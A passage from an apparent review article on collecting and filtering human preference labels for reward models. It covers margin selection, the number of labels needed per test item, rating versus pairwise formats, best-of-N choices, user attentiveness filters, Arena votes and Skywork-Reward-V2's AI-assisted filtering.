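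Very clear pairs did more harm than very close ones here, which fits Yang and colleagues' results better than Lin and colleagues'. The low quality of the rejected responses may be part of the reason. With a margin of at least 4 on this scale, the rejected response can score no more than 5, so the model learns to avoid answers it might rarely give anyway. In a separate test with similar margins, pairs whose better response scored 8 or 9 gave much better results than those whose better response scored 6 or less.

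He and colleagues also compared prompts by how much the scores varied across five models' responses, and prompts with low variance worked best. This variance is between responses, not between annotators. When several responses are about equally good, people are more likely to disagree about which is best, so a disagreement filter would probably discard many of the comparisons from the prompts that worked best in this study.

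Researchers can also apply a margin to each criterion separately. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a method that turns each instruction into a list of yes-or-no requirements. An AI judge scores each response on every requirement 25 times, and a program checks requirements such as word counts where possible. Training then uses only the 40% of pairs with the largest difference on at least one requirement. Two responses with similar overall scores can pass this filter if each is clearly better on a different requirement. A margin on the overall score would remove such a pair, and human annotators who cared about different requirements would probably disagree about which response is better.

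| Study | Source of the labels | Pairs it favours | Comparison at equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | People | Large margins | Random subsets |
| Yang and colleagues | Reward model | Small margins | Random and large-margin pairs |
| *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* | People for one dataset, synthetic for three | Chosen by difficulty | Five other selection methods |
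| He and colleagues | AI judge | Moderate margins | Low and high margins |
| *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* | AI judge and programs | Largest difference on any requirement | Reward-model baselines also kept 40% |

Much of the evidence for close or moderate pairs therefore comes from labels with little or none of the noise that people add when they compare close pairs. A dataset with several human labels per pair, such as MultiPref, would allow a more direct test. Researchers could group its pairs by both the model's margin and the annotators' agreement, then train on equal numbers from each group. If training on pairs with small margins and high agreement improved the model most, a project could use margins to choose which pairs to label and repeat labels to decide which to keep.

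## How many labels per item a test set needs

Projects often buy more labels for each test item than for each training item, as TAILOR-CGO's team did. The usual reasoning is that a model can average over wrong labels during training, whereas a wrong label in a test set causes a good answer to be scored as a mistake. Researchers disagree about whether this justifies the cost, and their recommendations range from one label per test item to more than ten.

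### A theorem in favour of one label

In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) considered a test set used only to determine which of two models is more accurate. Each model makes a two-way choice on every item, as a reward model does when it predicts which of two responses people prefer. The correct answer is the one most annotators would choose, and each label matches it with probability q > 1/2. They proved that, with a large enough labeling budget, collecting one label per item is more likely to identify the better model than taking the majority of several labels on fewer items.

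Suppose the worse model is right with probability p, the better one with probability p + ε, and all errors are independent. On each item, the better model gains a point on the other if it alone matches the label, and loses a point if the other model alone does. The probabilities are

$$P(\text{gain}) = q\varepsilon + p(1-p-\varepsilon), \qquad P(\text{loss}) = (1-q)\varepsilon + p(1-p-\varepsilon)$$

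The average lead per item is therefore (2q − 1)ε. The table applies this to two reward models with 75% and 70% accuracy, labels that are 80% accurate, and a budget of 1,500 labels. The last column uses a normal approximation.

| Labels per item | Items | Label accuracy | Expected lead, in items | Chance that the better model wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 80% | 45 | 97% |
| 2, and a third on disagreement | 647 | 89.6% | 26 | 94% |
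| 3 | 500 | 89.6% | 20 | 91% |
| 5 | 300 | 94.2% | 13 | 88% |

Even perfect labels on 500 items would identify the better model only 96% of the time, slightly less often than noisy single labels on 1,500 items. Most of the uncertainty comes from variation in which items each model gets right, rather than from annotator errors. On 22.5% of items the better model is right and the worse one is wrong, while the reverse is true on 17.5%, so a small sample can easily favour the worse model even if every label is correct.

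The proof compares how fast the chance of a wrong result shrinks as the test set grows. If x, y and z are the probabilities that the better model gains a point, loses one or does neither, then by Cramér's theorem, a standard result on rare events, the chance that it fails to come out ahead on n items shrinks roughly as

$$\left(2\sqrt{xy} + z\right)^n$$

In the example, adding one item with three labels cuts this chance by about 0.20%, while adding three items with one label each cuts it by about 0.34%. To cover the general case, Dorner and Hardt start with labels that are right half the time. These carry no information, so neither method reduces the chance. They then show that the advantage of single labels grows as label accuracy rises. Because the theorem applies only to sufficiently large budgets, they also calculated exact results for nearly five billion combinations of settings with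 smaller budgets, and single labels were consistently best.

### When the theorem does not apply

The theorem also covers errors that are correlated between models and annotators, but only under certain conditions. The main one is that labels must be at least as accurate on items that only the better model gets right as on items that only the worse model gets right. This fails if the worse model has learned the annotators' mistakes, such as a preference for longer answers. Suppose that, in the example, labels are correct for 70% of the items that only the better model gets right and 80% of those that only the worse model gets right. One label per item then favours the worse model, and adding items makes the wrong result more certain. Majority labels favour the better model only once there are seven labels per item. This case matters for projects that test reward models, because many reward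 models are trained on labels from the same kind of annotators who label the test set.

Voting improves labels less when some items are much harder than others. The theorem also requires that this shortfall not fall disproportionately on the items that only the worse model gets right.

Single labels can also lose their advantage when items are expensive, at roughly the same item costs as for training data.

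Dorner and Hardt make a further exception for projects that need a model's actual accuracy instead of its rank. The reward model that is right 75% of the time would score 65% against single labels and about 70% against the majority of three labels. The theorem also covers only two-way choices, and they leave tests with more options as an open problem.

### Rankings from real annotators

Two experiments with real labels support the theorem. In *GENIE*, Khashabi, Stanovsky and colleagues (2021) had three crowdworkers judge each of 360 answers a language model had given to questions, and repeated this on three different days. They then resampled the labels to simulate smaller studies. The model's average score varied noticeably less with one label per item than with three labels per item on a third as many items. This held for yes-or-no judgements and five-point ratings, and for averages and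 majority votes.

Khashabi and colleagues planted test questions with known answers to catch careless annotators without collecting repeated labels. In an evaluation of translation systems, they identified five of 88 annotators as unreliable this way. Such annotators had sometimes done up to half the tasks in earlier trials, so a project that doesn't collect repeated labels needs a check like this.

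Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, studied rankings directly. Professional translators marked errors in translations of 181 documents by 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese machine translation systems. Three translators rated every system's version of each document. The team simulated many smaller studies by drawing from these ratings and measured how often one study confirmed another. A pair of studies counted as stable only if every two systems that differed significantly in the first study were in the same order in the second.

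Rating each document once gave consistently more stable results than rating half as many documents twice. Translators often disagreed about individual documents, where Kendall's tau between two translators' rankings of the systems averaged 0.40 for English–German and 0.29 for English–Chinese. When the team ranked the systems on all the documents that both translators had rated, tau rose to 0.69 and 0.85. Much of the disagreement therefore averaged out over many documents, without needing a second rating of each one.

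This is what basic statistics predicts for any score that is a simple average of labels. Let σ_b² be the variance between items and σ_w² the variance between labels on the same item. With N items, k labels on each and a budget B = N × k, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Nk} = \frac{k\,\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}{B}$$

For a fixed labeling budget, annotator disagreement adds the same amount to the variance of the estimate however many labels each item gets, but differences between items add more as the number of labels per item rises. One label per item is therefore best however much annotators disagree, as long as additional items cost nothing and labels vary independently.

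Labels do not vary independently if one annotator is harsher than the others and happens to judge most of one system's output. Riley and colleagues found that giving every system's version of a document to the same translator about doubled stability for English–German, compared with unrestricted assignment. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) similarly recommends testing models on the same items. If two models answer different questions, a difference in the questions' difficulty can look like a difference between the models. Neither precaution requires extra labels, whereas collecting a second label per item halves the number of items a fixed budget can cover.

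The translation study used experienced professionals and cautions that its results may not carry over to non-experts. The *GENIE* experiment partly fills that gap, but it tested the stability of one model's score, not of a ranking.

### Simulations in favour of many labels

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. No public dataset had enough labels per item for their purposes, so they built a simulator. It fits one probability distribution to the differences between items in a real dataset and another to the differences between people's answers to the same item. It can generate any number of items, with any number of simulated human answers to each. It also generates answers from two simulated models. Model A draws its answers from the same distribution as the people, so it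 imitates them perfectly, while model B draws from a slightly distorted version. The simulator repeats the comparison thousands of times to measure how reliably a significance test detects that A is better.

The main score for each model was its mean absolute error, the average distance between its mean answer to an item and the mean human answer. With the total budget fixed, the tests became more sensitive as the number of answers per item rose, and up to 100 per item could be worthwhile. Even with 1,000 items, detecting the difference between models A and B took at least 25 answers per item. When the score only counted the items on which A came closer than B to the mean human answer, adding items helped more than adding answers per item. A small change in an item's average rarely changes which model is closer, so extra answers on that item have little effect.

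*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to categorical answers, using five sets of human labels. Toxicity contains social media comments, DICES contains chatbot conversations rated for safety, and D3code contains text rated for offensiveness by people in 21 countries. JobsQ1 and JobsQ3 come from different questions about the same collection of tweets. The researchers tried total budgets from 100 to 50,000 labels and up to 500 labels per item. For each score, they looked for the smallest budget that could distinguish the two models.

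The table gives the results for two scores. Accuracy compares the model's most common answer to an item with the most common human answer. Total variation compares the full distributions by taking half the sum of the absolute differences between the share of people and the share of model answers in each category.

| Dataset | Smallest budget for accuracy | Best labels per item | Smallest budget for total variation | Best labels per item |
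|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| JobsQ1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| JobsQ3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

For every dataset, at least one score needed no more than 1,000 labels in total, almost always with more than ten labels per item. For accuracy, one or two labels per item were best on four of the five datasets. The exception was JobsQ3, which has 12 categories, so the most common answer is hard to identify from a few labels. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, two of the researchers, Korn and Welty (2026), conclude that the usual three to five raters per item are often too few. They recommend more items for testing agreement with the majority and more raters for capturing the range of opinion.

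The best designs for total variation have too few items to use unchanged. A budget of 1,000 labels at 120 per item covers about eight items, and a budget of 250 at 240 per item covers one. This works in the simulator because simulated items have no subject matter, so a few can represent the rest. A real model might be good at coding and poor at medical advice, and eight items would be too few to show that.

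The advantage of many labels can also be small. In one set of simulations based on Toxicity, with 2,500 labels in total, the better model came out ahead on total variation 86% of the time with one label on each of 2,500 items, 77% with 25 labels on each of 100 items, and 87% with 250 labels on each of ten items. On accuracy, it came out ahead 86% of the time with one label per item but only 23% with 250, probably in part because ties are common on a ten-item test.

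The models in these simulations also give as many answers to each item as the people do. Some of the benefit of a larger k therefore comes from averaging over the model's answers, which a project can do without paying for more human labels. Pandita and colleagues have not checked their recommendations on newly collected data, because the labels would have exceeded their budget.

### Which model is right, and which model matches the spread

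The two sides disagree mostly because they are estimating different quantities. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B on every item. A model that always chooses A matches the majority every time but leaves out the other 40% of people. A model that chooses A in 60% of its answers reproduces the spread of opinion exactly, even though it matches the majority only 60% of the time.

Single labels are enough to show which model matches the majority more often. The model that always chooses A will match 60% of the labels, and the other model will match 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. This ranking is correct, and more items will make it more certain.

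If the goal is to find which model better matches the spread of human labels, single labels can give the wrong answer. With one human label and one model answer per item, total variation is 0 if the two match and 1 if they differ. It averages 0.40 for the model that always chooses A and 0.48 for the model that reproduces the spread, so the wrong model scores better. Adding items will not help, because the error comes from the score. With many labels and answers per item, the averages approach 0.40 and 0, which puts the models in the correct order.

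But repeated labels are not the only solution. If each model states a probability P that a person will choose A, a project can use the squared error against single labels. If a share s of people choose A, the expected squared error is

$$(P - s)^2 + s(1-s)$$

The second term is the same for every model, so the model with the lower average is closer to the true split. In the example, a model that states 100% averages 0.40 and one that states 60% averages 0.24. This score is an average over labels, so the variance formula applies and one label per item is again the best use of the budget. Reward models based on Bradley-Terry already produce these probabilities.

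Single labels show which of these models is closer to the split, but not how close it is, because s(1 − s) is unknown. A second label on a sample of items can provide an estimate of s(1 − s), since two people will disagree on a fraction 2s(1 − s) of items. A project needs many labels on the same item mainly to measure how people divide on that particular item, or if its models give answers without probabilities.

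### Many labels or many people

The earlier simulations treat every label as if it came from a different person. In practice, one annotator usually judges many items, so a strict or careless annotator affects the labels on all of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tested how much this matters by resampling real labels. They used DICES, in which all 123 raters judged all 350 conversations. This let them draw either a new set of raters for each conversation or one set for all of them.

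When the researchers used the same set of raters for every conversation instead of a new set for each, the best number of labels per item for mean absolute error rose from 40 to 100, the largest number they tried. Toxicity's raters had worked in groups whose members all judged the same 20 comments. When the researchers kept those groups together, the best number rose from 9 to 20 and the smallest sufficient budget from 500 to 1,000 labels. For accuracy on Toxicity, one label per item remained best, but the smallest sufficient budget rose from 500 to 2,500 labels.

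These results are good evidence that ignoring individual raters makes a test look more reliable than it is, but weaker evidence for collecting many labels per item. When the same raters judge every conversation, the number of labels per item equals the number of raters in the study, so "one label per item" means that one person labelled everything. A project could instead give each item one label and spread the items over 100 people, but the study did not test that design.

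Single labels were not always best for accuracy in this study. The best number of labels per item was 40 on DICES and 100 on D3code. This is probably partly because the simulated models' answers are also votes among k draws, so a larger k makes both the model's answer and the human label less random. In Dorner and Hardt's theorem, each model gives one fixed answer, so voting can improve only the label.

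The choice of annotators can matter as much as their number. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared crowdworkers' and screened experts' labels for the same 10,461 pairs in MultiPref, with two annotators from each group labelling every pair. The groups picked opposite winners on 29.8% of pairs but ranked the six models in the same order.

The 29.8% depends heavily on how Jha broke ties. The two experts disagreed on half of the pairs, and the rule broke ties in favour of the response labelled A. Under other rules, the share of reversals was as low as 2.5%. It was 9.2% on the 2,885 pairs where both groups were unanimous, so no tie-breaking was needed. These pairs are easier, so Jha treats 9.2% as a minimum.

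Reversals on individual pairs largely cancelled out in the models' win rates, which typically moved by about two percentage points between the groups. This usually didn't change the order, because most neighbouring models were at least 2.5 points apart. Two models were only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places. Jha estimates that changing the annotators would change at least one model's rank 28% of the time in a six-model ranking like this one, but 86% of the time with ten models across the same range of win rates.

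More labels from the same group would not solve this problem. If the six models appeared equally often, each win rate is based on about 3,500 comparisons, and its sampling error is already below one percentage point. Anyone who wants to rank closely matched models should therefore decide whose preferences the test should represent before deciding how many labels to buy.

### Discarding contested test items

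Some benchmarks use repeated labels to remove disputed items instead of settling them. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), three doctoral students labelled each test item, and the team discarded 15% of items because the preferences conflicted. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) had three annotators with doctorates rank research reports, discuss their differences and discard the cases they still could not settle. Agreement rose from 63% to about 85% after discussion, although the later judgements were no longer independent.

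When each item has two labels on a two-way choice, discarding the items whose labels disagree cannot change which model scores highest. Every model matches exactly one of the two labels on such an item, so these items add the same amount to each model's total. Discarding them does, however, raise every model's score.

In the earlier example of a dataset that is half easy and half hard, annotators mislabel 5% of easy items and 40% of hard ones. Suppose two models are both right on 95% of the easy items, but one is right on 80% of the hard items and the other on 60%. They score about 73% and 71% against all the labels, and about 83% and 80% after a disagreement filter. Scores from filtered and unfiltered benchmarks therefore aren't comparable.

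Requiring three or more annotators to agree unanimously can also change how models rank. A two-to-one vote is weak evidence for the majority's answer, and discarding the item loses that evidence. If two models do equally well on obvious items and differ only on contested ones, requiring unanimity can remove most of the items that distinguish them.

Models often fail on contested items. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) collected 100 labels for each item in tests of everyday reasoning. Models' accuracy fell from about 90% on the items with the most agreement to about 50% on those with the least. The drop is partly due to the labels, because when people are almost evenly divided, a model can only guess which answer the majority chose. Removing these items would make a benchmark easier, but some of the difficulty removed would be noise.

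Items without unanimous labels can make up most of a test set. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people judged each response, and all five agreed on only about 25% of the responses. An AI judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts scored 0.93 against the human verdict on those unanimous items and did worse where people agreed less. Testing the judge only on unanimous items would have made it look reliable for conversations in general.

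Filtering also narrows what a benchmark tests. In MultiPref, it would remove many of the pairs that involve refusals. *DeepResearch RewardBench* first removed pairs whose scores from an AI judge differed by more than 10 points out of 100, to keep the test difficult. It then removed the pairs on which people could not agree, which tended to make the test easier because some of these were the closest comparisons left. A project can avoid this loss by keeping contested items and reporting results separately for each level of agreement, which also shows how much of a model's score comes from the easy items.

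## Other ways to collect preferences, from rating scales to AI judges

Relabelling and disagreement filters correct the labels afterwards, without changing the question or the annotators. A project can also change the question, find people better able to answer it, or use AI judges for much of the work. All three can improve label reliability without a second human label on every item, but they affect coverage and cost differently.

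### Ratings or choices

A rating scores one response on a fixed scale, and a pairwise choice picks the better of two. People use rating scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts rated Chinese paintings from 1 to 5. The experts' individual averages ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their ratings at either extreme ranged from 10% to 81%. Pairwise choices avoid this problem because they don't use a scale.

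The experts worked in three panels of five, each assigned a different type of painting. Each panel rated 50 paintings on five criteria. Two days later, it compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs, with ties allowed. Zhao and colleagues then converted each expert's ratings into choices on the same pairs, counting the higher-rated painting as the winner and equal ratings as a tie.

| Agreement on the same pairs | Choices | Converted ratings |
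|---|---|---|
| At least four of five experts agree | 65.6% | 52.7% |
| All five agree | 42.4% | 28.7% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.373 | 0.306 |

The coarse rating scale probably explains much of this gap. An expert who slightly prefers one of two good paintings may rate both 4, which the conversion counts as a tie, while a colleague may rate them 5 and 4, which counts as a win. The experts also already knew the paintings when they made their choices, which gave the choices an advantage. Differences in how harshly experts rate can't explain the gap, because the conversion compares each expert's ratings only with that expert's other ratings.

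Choices took about 108 expert-hours in total and ratings about 7. A pair took around 42 seconds on average and a single painting around 34, so most of the extra time came from the number of pairs. For each type of painting, one expert's choices took about seven hours and produced a ranking that correlated 0.860 with the full panel's. Three experts' ratings took less than an hour and a half and produced a ranking that correlated 0.910. This comparison somewhat favors the ratings, because each ranking was checked against its own panel's and three experts make up more of a panel than one. Even so, ratings look like the better option when a project has many items to rank and little time.

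Preference data usually involve only two responses per prompt, so annotators read both whether they rate or choose, and the two formats cost about the same. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators rated each response's helpfulness and then chose between the two. The strength of preference had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in ratings, though some of that may reflect annotators wanting to be consistent with ratings they had just given. In 45.5% of pairs with equal ratings, the combined choices still favoured one response, so choices captured some distinctions that ratings missed.

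Wang and colleagues trained reward models on each kind of label and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons. The model trained on ratings scored 93.0. A standard Bradley-Terry model trained on the choices scored 91.5, but one that also used the strength of preference scored 92.7. Its training loss was

$$L = -m \log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

where σ is the logistic function, r_c and r_r are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, and m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". A "much better" label therefore counts as much as three slight ones.

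Training first on ratings and then on choices with this loss gave a score of 93.7. A test of this size leaves about one point of uncertainty in each score, so the two formats are effectively tied, and the benefit of combining them is plausible but small. The ratings dataset also had about 50% more prompts, because the choices were filtered more strictly. These results support recording how strong each preference is, which takes an annotator no extra reading.

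Ratings can also show that both responses are good or both are bad, which a choice between them can't. Zhao and colleagues combined ratings and choices, using choices to rank paintings and a few paintings with closely matching ratings to set the scale. Two statistical methods for turning choices into scores then differed by an average of 0.157 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.282 when the scale wasn't set this way.

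### Best-of-N choices

An annotator can also pick the best of N responses. The project then pairs the winner with either a random other response or the worst one. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyses what a reward model learns from such pairs.

A larger N makes the comparisons clearer. The chance that the winner comes from the top tenth of all possible responses is 1 − 0.9^N, or 19% for N = 2 and 81% for N = 16. Suppose that the rejected response is drawn independently, and let F be the share of possible responses that a given response beats. If there are very many possible responses, the gap that a Bradley-Terry model learns between responses A and B is

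$$r_A - r_B = (N-1)\log\frac{F_A}{F_B}$$

The order of the responses is correct for any N, but the gaps between them grow with N. The gap between a response at the 75th percentile and one at the 50th is 0.4 when N is 2 and 6.1 when N is 16. A wide gap is easier to learn from few labels, but it no longer indicates what share of people prefer A to B, which matters to a project that wants to record disagreement.

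Coverage gets worse as N increases. Two below-average responses are compared only if all N are below average, which happens 25% of the time with N = 2 and once in 65,536 times with N = 16. A model trained on these pairs learns little about which of two poor answers is worse.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the trade-off with responses from an 8-billion-parameter model. When labels were scarce, a larger N gave more accurate reward models. For example, 2,048 labels with N = 16 did as well as 8,192 with N = 2. The advantage disappeared when labels were plentiful. In a separate test on synthetic data, N = 2 eventually beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points.

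But saving labels does not necessarily save annotators' time. The labels in the test came from a reward model, which can score 16 responses almost as easily as two. A person would have had to read 32,768 responses for the best-of-16 data and 16,384 for the pairs. Pukdee and colleagues estimate that finding the best response takes at most log₂N comparisons, or four for N = 16, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. The whole tournament takes N − 1 comparisons, or 15. The best-of-16 data would therefore take about 31,000 comparisons, nearly four times as many as the pairs. People also make mistakes. If the best response wins each comparison 80% of the time, it survives all four rounds only 41% of the time. Large values of N are much better suited to images that people can judge at a glance than to long texts.

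The choice of responses matters as well as their number. In a test on safety data, adding low-scoring responses improved the reward model, while adding high-scoring ones made it much worse. Pukdee and colleagues expected this, because responses of middling quality help to separate harmful answers from acceptable ones. A project can change its mix of responses without buying more labels.

### Ratings first, comparisons later

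A project trying to find the best few of many candidates, such as models or prompts, can switch formats along the way. In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) developed a method that mixes thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings with pairwise comparisons. It estimates each candidate's quality and how uncertain that estimate is. It then calculates how much quality the project can expect to lose by including a candidate that doesn't belong in the top group or leaving out one that does. Next, it chooses the evaluation that should reduce this loss most for its cost. Near the end of the budget, the method switches to evaluations that could immediately change the selection.

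In simulations, the method mostly collected ratings with the first half of the budget, then moved to comparisons between candidates near the cut-off. Ratings were right 75% of the time and comparisons 85%. The budget was equivalent to four ratings per candidate.

Using ratings alone lost between 1.3 and 16 times as much quality as using the mixture. Using comparisons alone was about as good as the mixture when a comparison cost twice as much as a rating. When the cost rose to three times as much, the loss increased by 57% to 167% with comparisons alone and by 43% to 88% with the mixture. The expert comparisons of paintings took only about a quarter longer than ratings, and with so small a difference, adding ratings would probably help little.

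A much simpler rule spends half the budget on ratings and the rest on comparisons, but chooses candidates using the same calculations as the full method. It did worse than the full method in 22 of 24 settings, by up to 29%. The approach is designed to collect little data on weak candidates, so it suits picking winners, but the data would make a poor training set.

### Users judging answers to their own prompts

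Some chat products occasionally show a user two answers and ask which is better. Users know what they meant by the prompt, so they avoid one cause of disagreement among hired annotators, who may read an ambiguous prompt differently. Their prompts also give good coverage of real use. But nobody pays users to be careful, and the company can't run the usual checks, because each prompt is unique and it can't plant test questions in a user's conversation.

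Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a check that needs no repeat labels. The two answers come from a stronger and a weaker model. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's answer more often than not, whereas users who click at random will choose it half the time. If attentive people prefer the stronger model's answer on a share μ of prompts, a user with attentiveness η, between 0 and 1, chooses it with probability

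$$\frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

The company can estimate μ by having its own staff label a few dozen pairs. An algorithm then alternates between estimating how attentiveness varies across all users and estimating each user's level. Finally, the company drops all labels from the least attentive users.

With μ at 74%, a fully attentive user chooses the stronger model 74% of the time, and a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 chooses it 55% of the time. After 50 choices, each user's observed share is uncertain by 12 to 14 points, so some users end up in the wrong group. A wider gap between the models makes attentive and inattentive users easier to tell apart, but more people see a poor answer.

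Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each. In the main tests, they kept the most attentive 80% and trained a model with DPO. The table gives its win rate against the untrained model.

| Source of prompts | Simulated users | All users | Most attentive 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Mostly attentive, some careless | 63% | 67% |
| UltraFeedback | Attentiveness varies gradually | 58% | 64% |
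| HelpSteer3 | Mostly attentive, some careless | 67% | 73% |
| HelpSteer3 | Attentiveness varies gradually | 67% | 68% |

When both answers came from the same model, the filter had no usable signal and made no difference. A filter based on the users' true attentiveness would have raised the win rate from 59% to 67%.

These users all shared one taste, because a reward model made every attentive choice, but real users have different tastes. Suppose a careful person likes the weaker model's plainer style and chooses the stronger model only 60% of the time, when μ is 74%. The formula gives this person an attentiveness of 0.42, the same as someone who clicks at random on more than half of the pairs. The method could therefore remove people with unusual tastes, although it would keep every close or divisive item from the users who remain. A test on real users could check for this by asking some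 of the rejected users to repeat a few choices.

### Public votes

On public voting sites such as Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. As with votes inside a chat product, most prompts get a single label. The labels cost little, but visitors decide for themselves whether to take part, so neither they nor their prompts are a random sample.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* compares reward models trained on about 40 public datasets, one model per dataset, using the same tests. The model trained on 100,000 Arena votes was the best at predicting other Arena votes, with 69.4% accuracy, while the best model trained on data from elsewhere reached 66.6%. But on RM-Bench, which tests whether a model prefers correct content regardless of style, the Arena-trained model scored only 58.4%, while many others scored above 70%.

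The votes are therefore good evidence of what visitors to the site like and much weaker evidence of which answer is correct. Some of the advantage on Arena votes may also exist because the training and test data contain similar prompts. A disagreement filter would not fix the weakness on correctness if visitors agree on a polished answer that contains an error.

### Paying for careful work, and making it easier

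Cai and Li suggest rewarding attentive users with points or badges. With paid annotators, the difficulty is deciding what to reward. A flat fee per label encourages annotators to work quickly, and a bonus for correct answers is possible only on questions with a known answer. A third option is a bonus for matching another annotator.

Two annotators who are each right 80% of the time match on 68% of two-way choices, and a random clicker matches a careful annotator on 50%. If annotators earn a bonus for matching, careful work therefore raises their chance of getting it by 18 percentage points. With a 10-cent bonus, that is worth 1.8 cents per label. If careful reading takes an extra minute per label, the extra work pays about $1.08 an hour, which few people would slow down for.

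A larger bonus makes collusion more attractive, since annotators who all choose the left-hand answer will always match. The project can remove this incentive by subtracting the rate at which the same annotators match on unrelated items. The colluding annotators then score 100 − 100 = 0, and the careful annotators score 68 − 50 = 18. But annotators who always choose the longer answer score 100 − 50 = 50, well above the careful ones. Paying for agreement therefore rewards a shared shortcut and penalises sincere minority tastes. The TAILOR-CGO team paid bonuses but also changed its workers, so its results don't settle how well incentives work.

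There is clearer evidence for helping annotators judge well. The Skywork team had the same annotators check three similar sets of pairs, then trained a reward model on each. When the annotators saw only the conversation and two responses, the average benchmark score rose by 0.4 points over the starting model. It rose by 1.1 points when they also had AI-written notes on what a good answer needed, and by 3.2 points when they could use search engines and AI assistants as well. The three sets differed by up to 0.6 points before the test, so the 0.4-point gain may be chance, but the 3.2-point gain is too large for that.

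Better tools can remove errors that a second annotator would repeat, such as believing a false claim that sounds right. They also make labeling slower. In this project, each pair took between 10 seconds and five minutes to label and cost between $0.10 and $0.70.

### From human-checked labels to AI filtering

The Skywork team used these human labels to guide AI judges in assessing 40 million preference pairs from public datasets. More than 99% of the pairs contained AI-written prompts or responses. The process described in *Skywork-Reward-V2* has two stages, and only the first involves people.

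1. Language models describe each pair in a starting pool. They note the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, and what a good answer would need.
2. People check some of the pairs with the help of search engines and AI assistants, and make the final decision themselves.
3. The team trains a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and tests it on the human-checked ones.
4. Where the reward model is wrong or unsure, the team looks for similar pairs in the pool. It retrieves eight for each wrong answer. For a right answer given with probability p, it retrieves 8(1 − p), rounded up, so a confident right answer leads to only one.
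5. Several language models label the retrieved pairs, with similar human-checked pairs as examples. Each model answers more than once, and the team combines the answers first within each model and then across models.
6. The team repeats steps 3 to 5, eight times in all, until it has about a million pairs.
7. In the second stage, the team trains another reward model on the human-checked pairs alone. It keeps a public pair only if this model agrees with the recorded label and either the main reward model or the AI judges agree too.

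This left 26 million pairs. Fewer than 20 people did the human checking, producing 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total. At 50 cents each, human labels for all 26 million pairs would have cost $13 million.

Filtering mattered more than volume. In tests on an early version with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs gave no improvement over the small starting set, whereas adding filtered pairs kept raising the score. These tests are weaker evidence against labelling each item once than they may appear, because the 12 million pairs had only automatic labels. The team had put all the human-labelled pairs into the first stage, and mistakes by AI judges are less likely to average out than independent human mistakes.

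Human guidance also raised scores. By the end of the first stage, reward models trained on the filtered data averaged 79.0, compared with 74.2 when the team used AI judges and a reward model to filter the same data without human examples. In a smaller, single-round test, AI judges alone raised the score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3.

### Whose taste the filter applies

The main objection to this approach is that an AI filter can bias the data toward the judges' preferences. If the judges favor confident, well-formatted answers, they will remove the pairs in which people preferred something plainer, and the remaining data will look cleaner because the labels all favor the same style. Unlike an ordinary disagreement filter, which removes items that divide people, an AI filter can also remove items on which people agree with each other but not with the judges.

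Wang and colleagues found a possible example in an earlier Skywork reward model, whose training data included judgements by GPT-4. On test questions labelled by humans, it scored within 2.2 points of their own model, which had learned from human labels. On questions labelled by GPT-4, it scored 10.8 to 19.2 points higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Skywork model had learned GPT-4's preferences. The two models also differed in other ways, but a general difference in quality should have appeared on the human-labelled questions too.

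The *Skywork-Reward-V2* team compared its filter's decisions with human annotators' judgments. Annotators agreed with 86% of the labels the filter kept and 92% of its reversals. Filters built from two older reward models did much worse. Annotators agreed with 69% to 72% of the labels those filters kept and 57% to 61% of their reversals.

If those rates held across the whole collection and all 14 million rejected labels were reversed, only about 59% of the original 40 million labels would match people's judgements. By the earlier (1 − 2e)² formula, each label would then be worth about 3% of an error-free one, which would help explain why the unfiltered pairs added so little.

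This check shows that the filter follows the standard of the people who guided it, but not that others share that standard. The annotators worked from detailed guidelines, prioritized objective and uncontroversial pairs, and threw out pairs they couldn't decide. The team says that the process may not fully capture minority preferences. Over 95% of the pairs are in English.

The strongest outside evidence comes from Arena votes, because the voters had no connection with the project. The team's best model trained only on the 26 million pairs predicted 77.3% of the votes correctly, compared with 67.7% for GPT-4o and 64.2% for the best earlier open reward models. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the better style, it scored 86.5%, while none of the nine earlier models scored above 62.8%. So the filter doesn't seem to have taught the model a crude preference for style,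 which is a well-known bias. The model fits many Arena visitors' tastes better than earlier models did, but whether it serves people with less common values remains untested.

### Panels of AI judges

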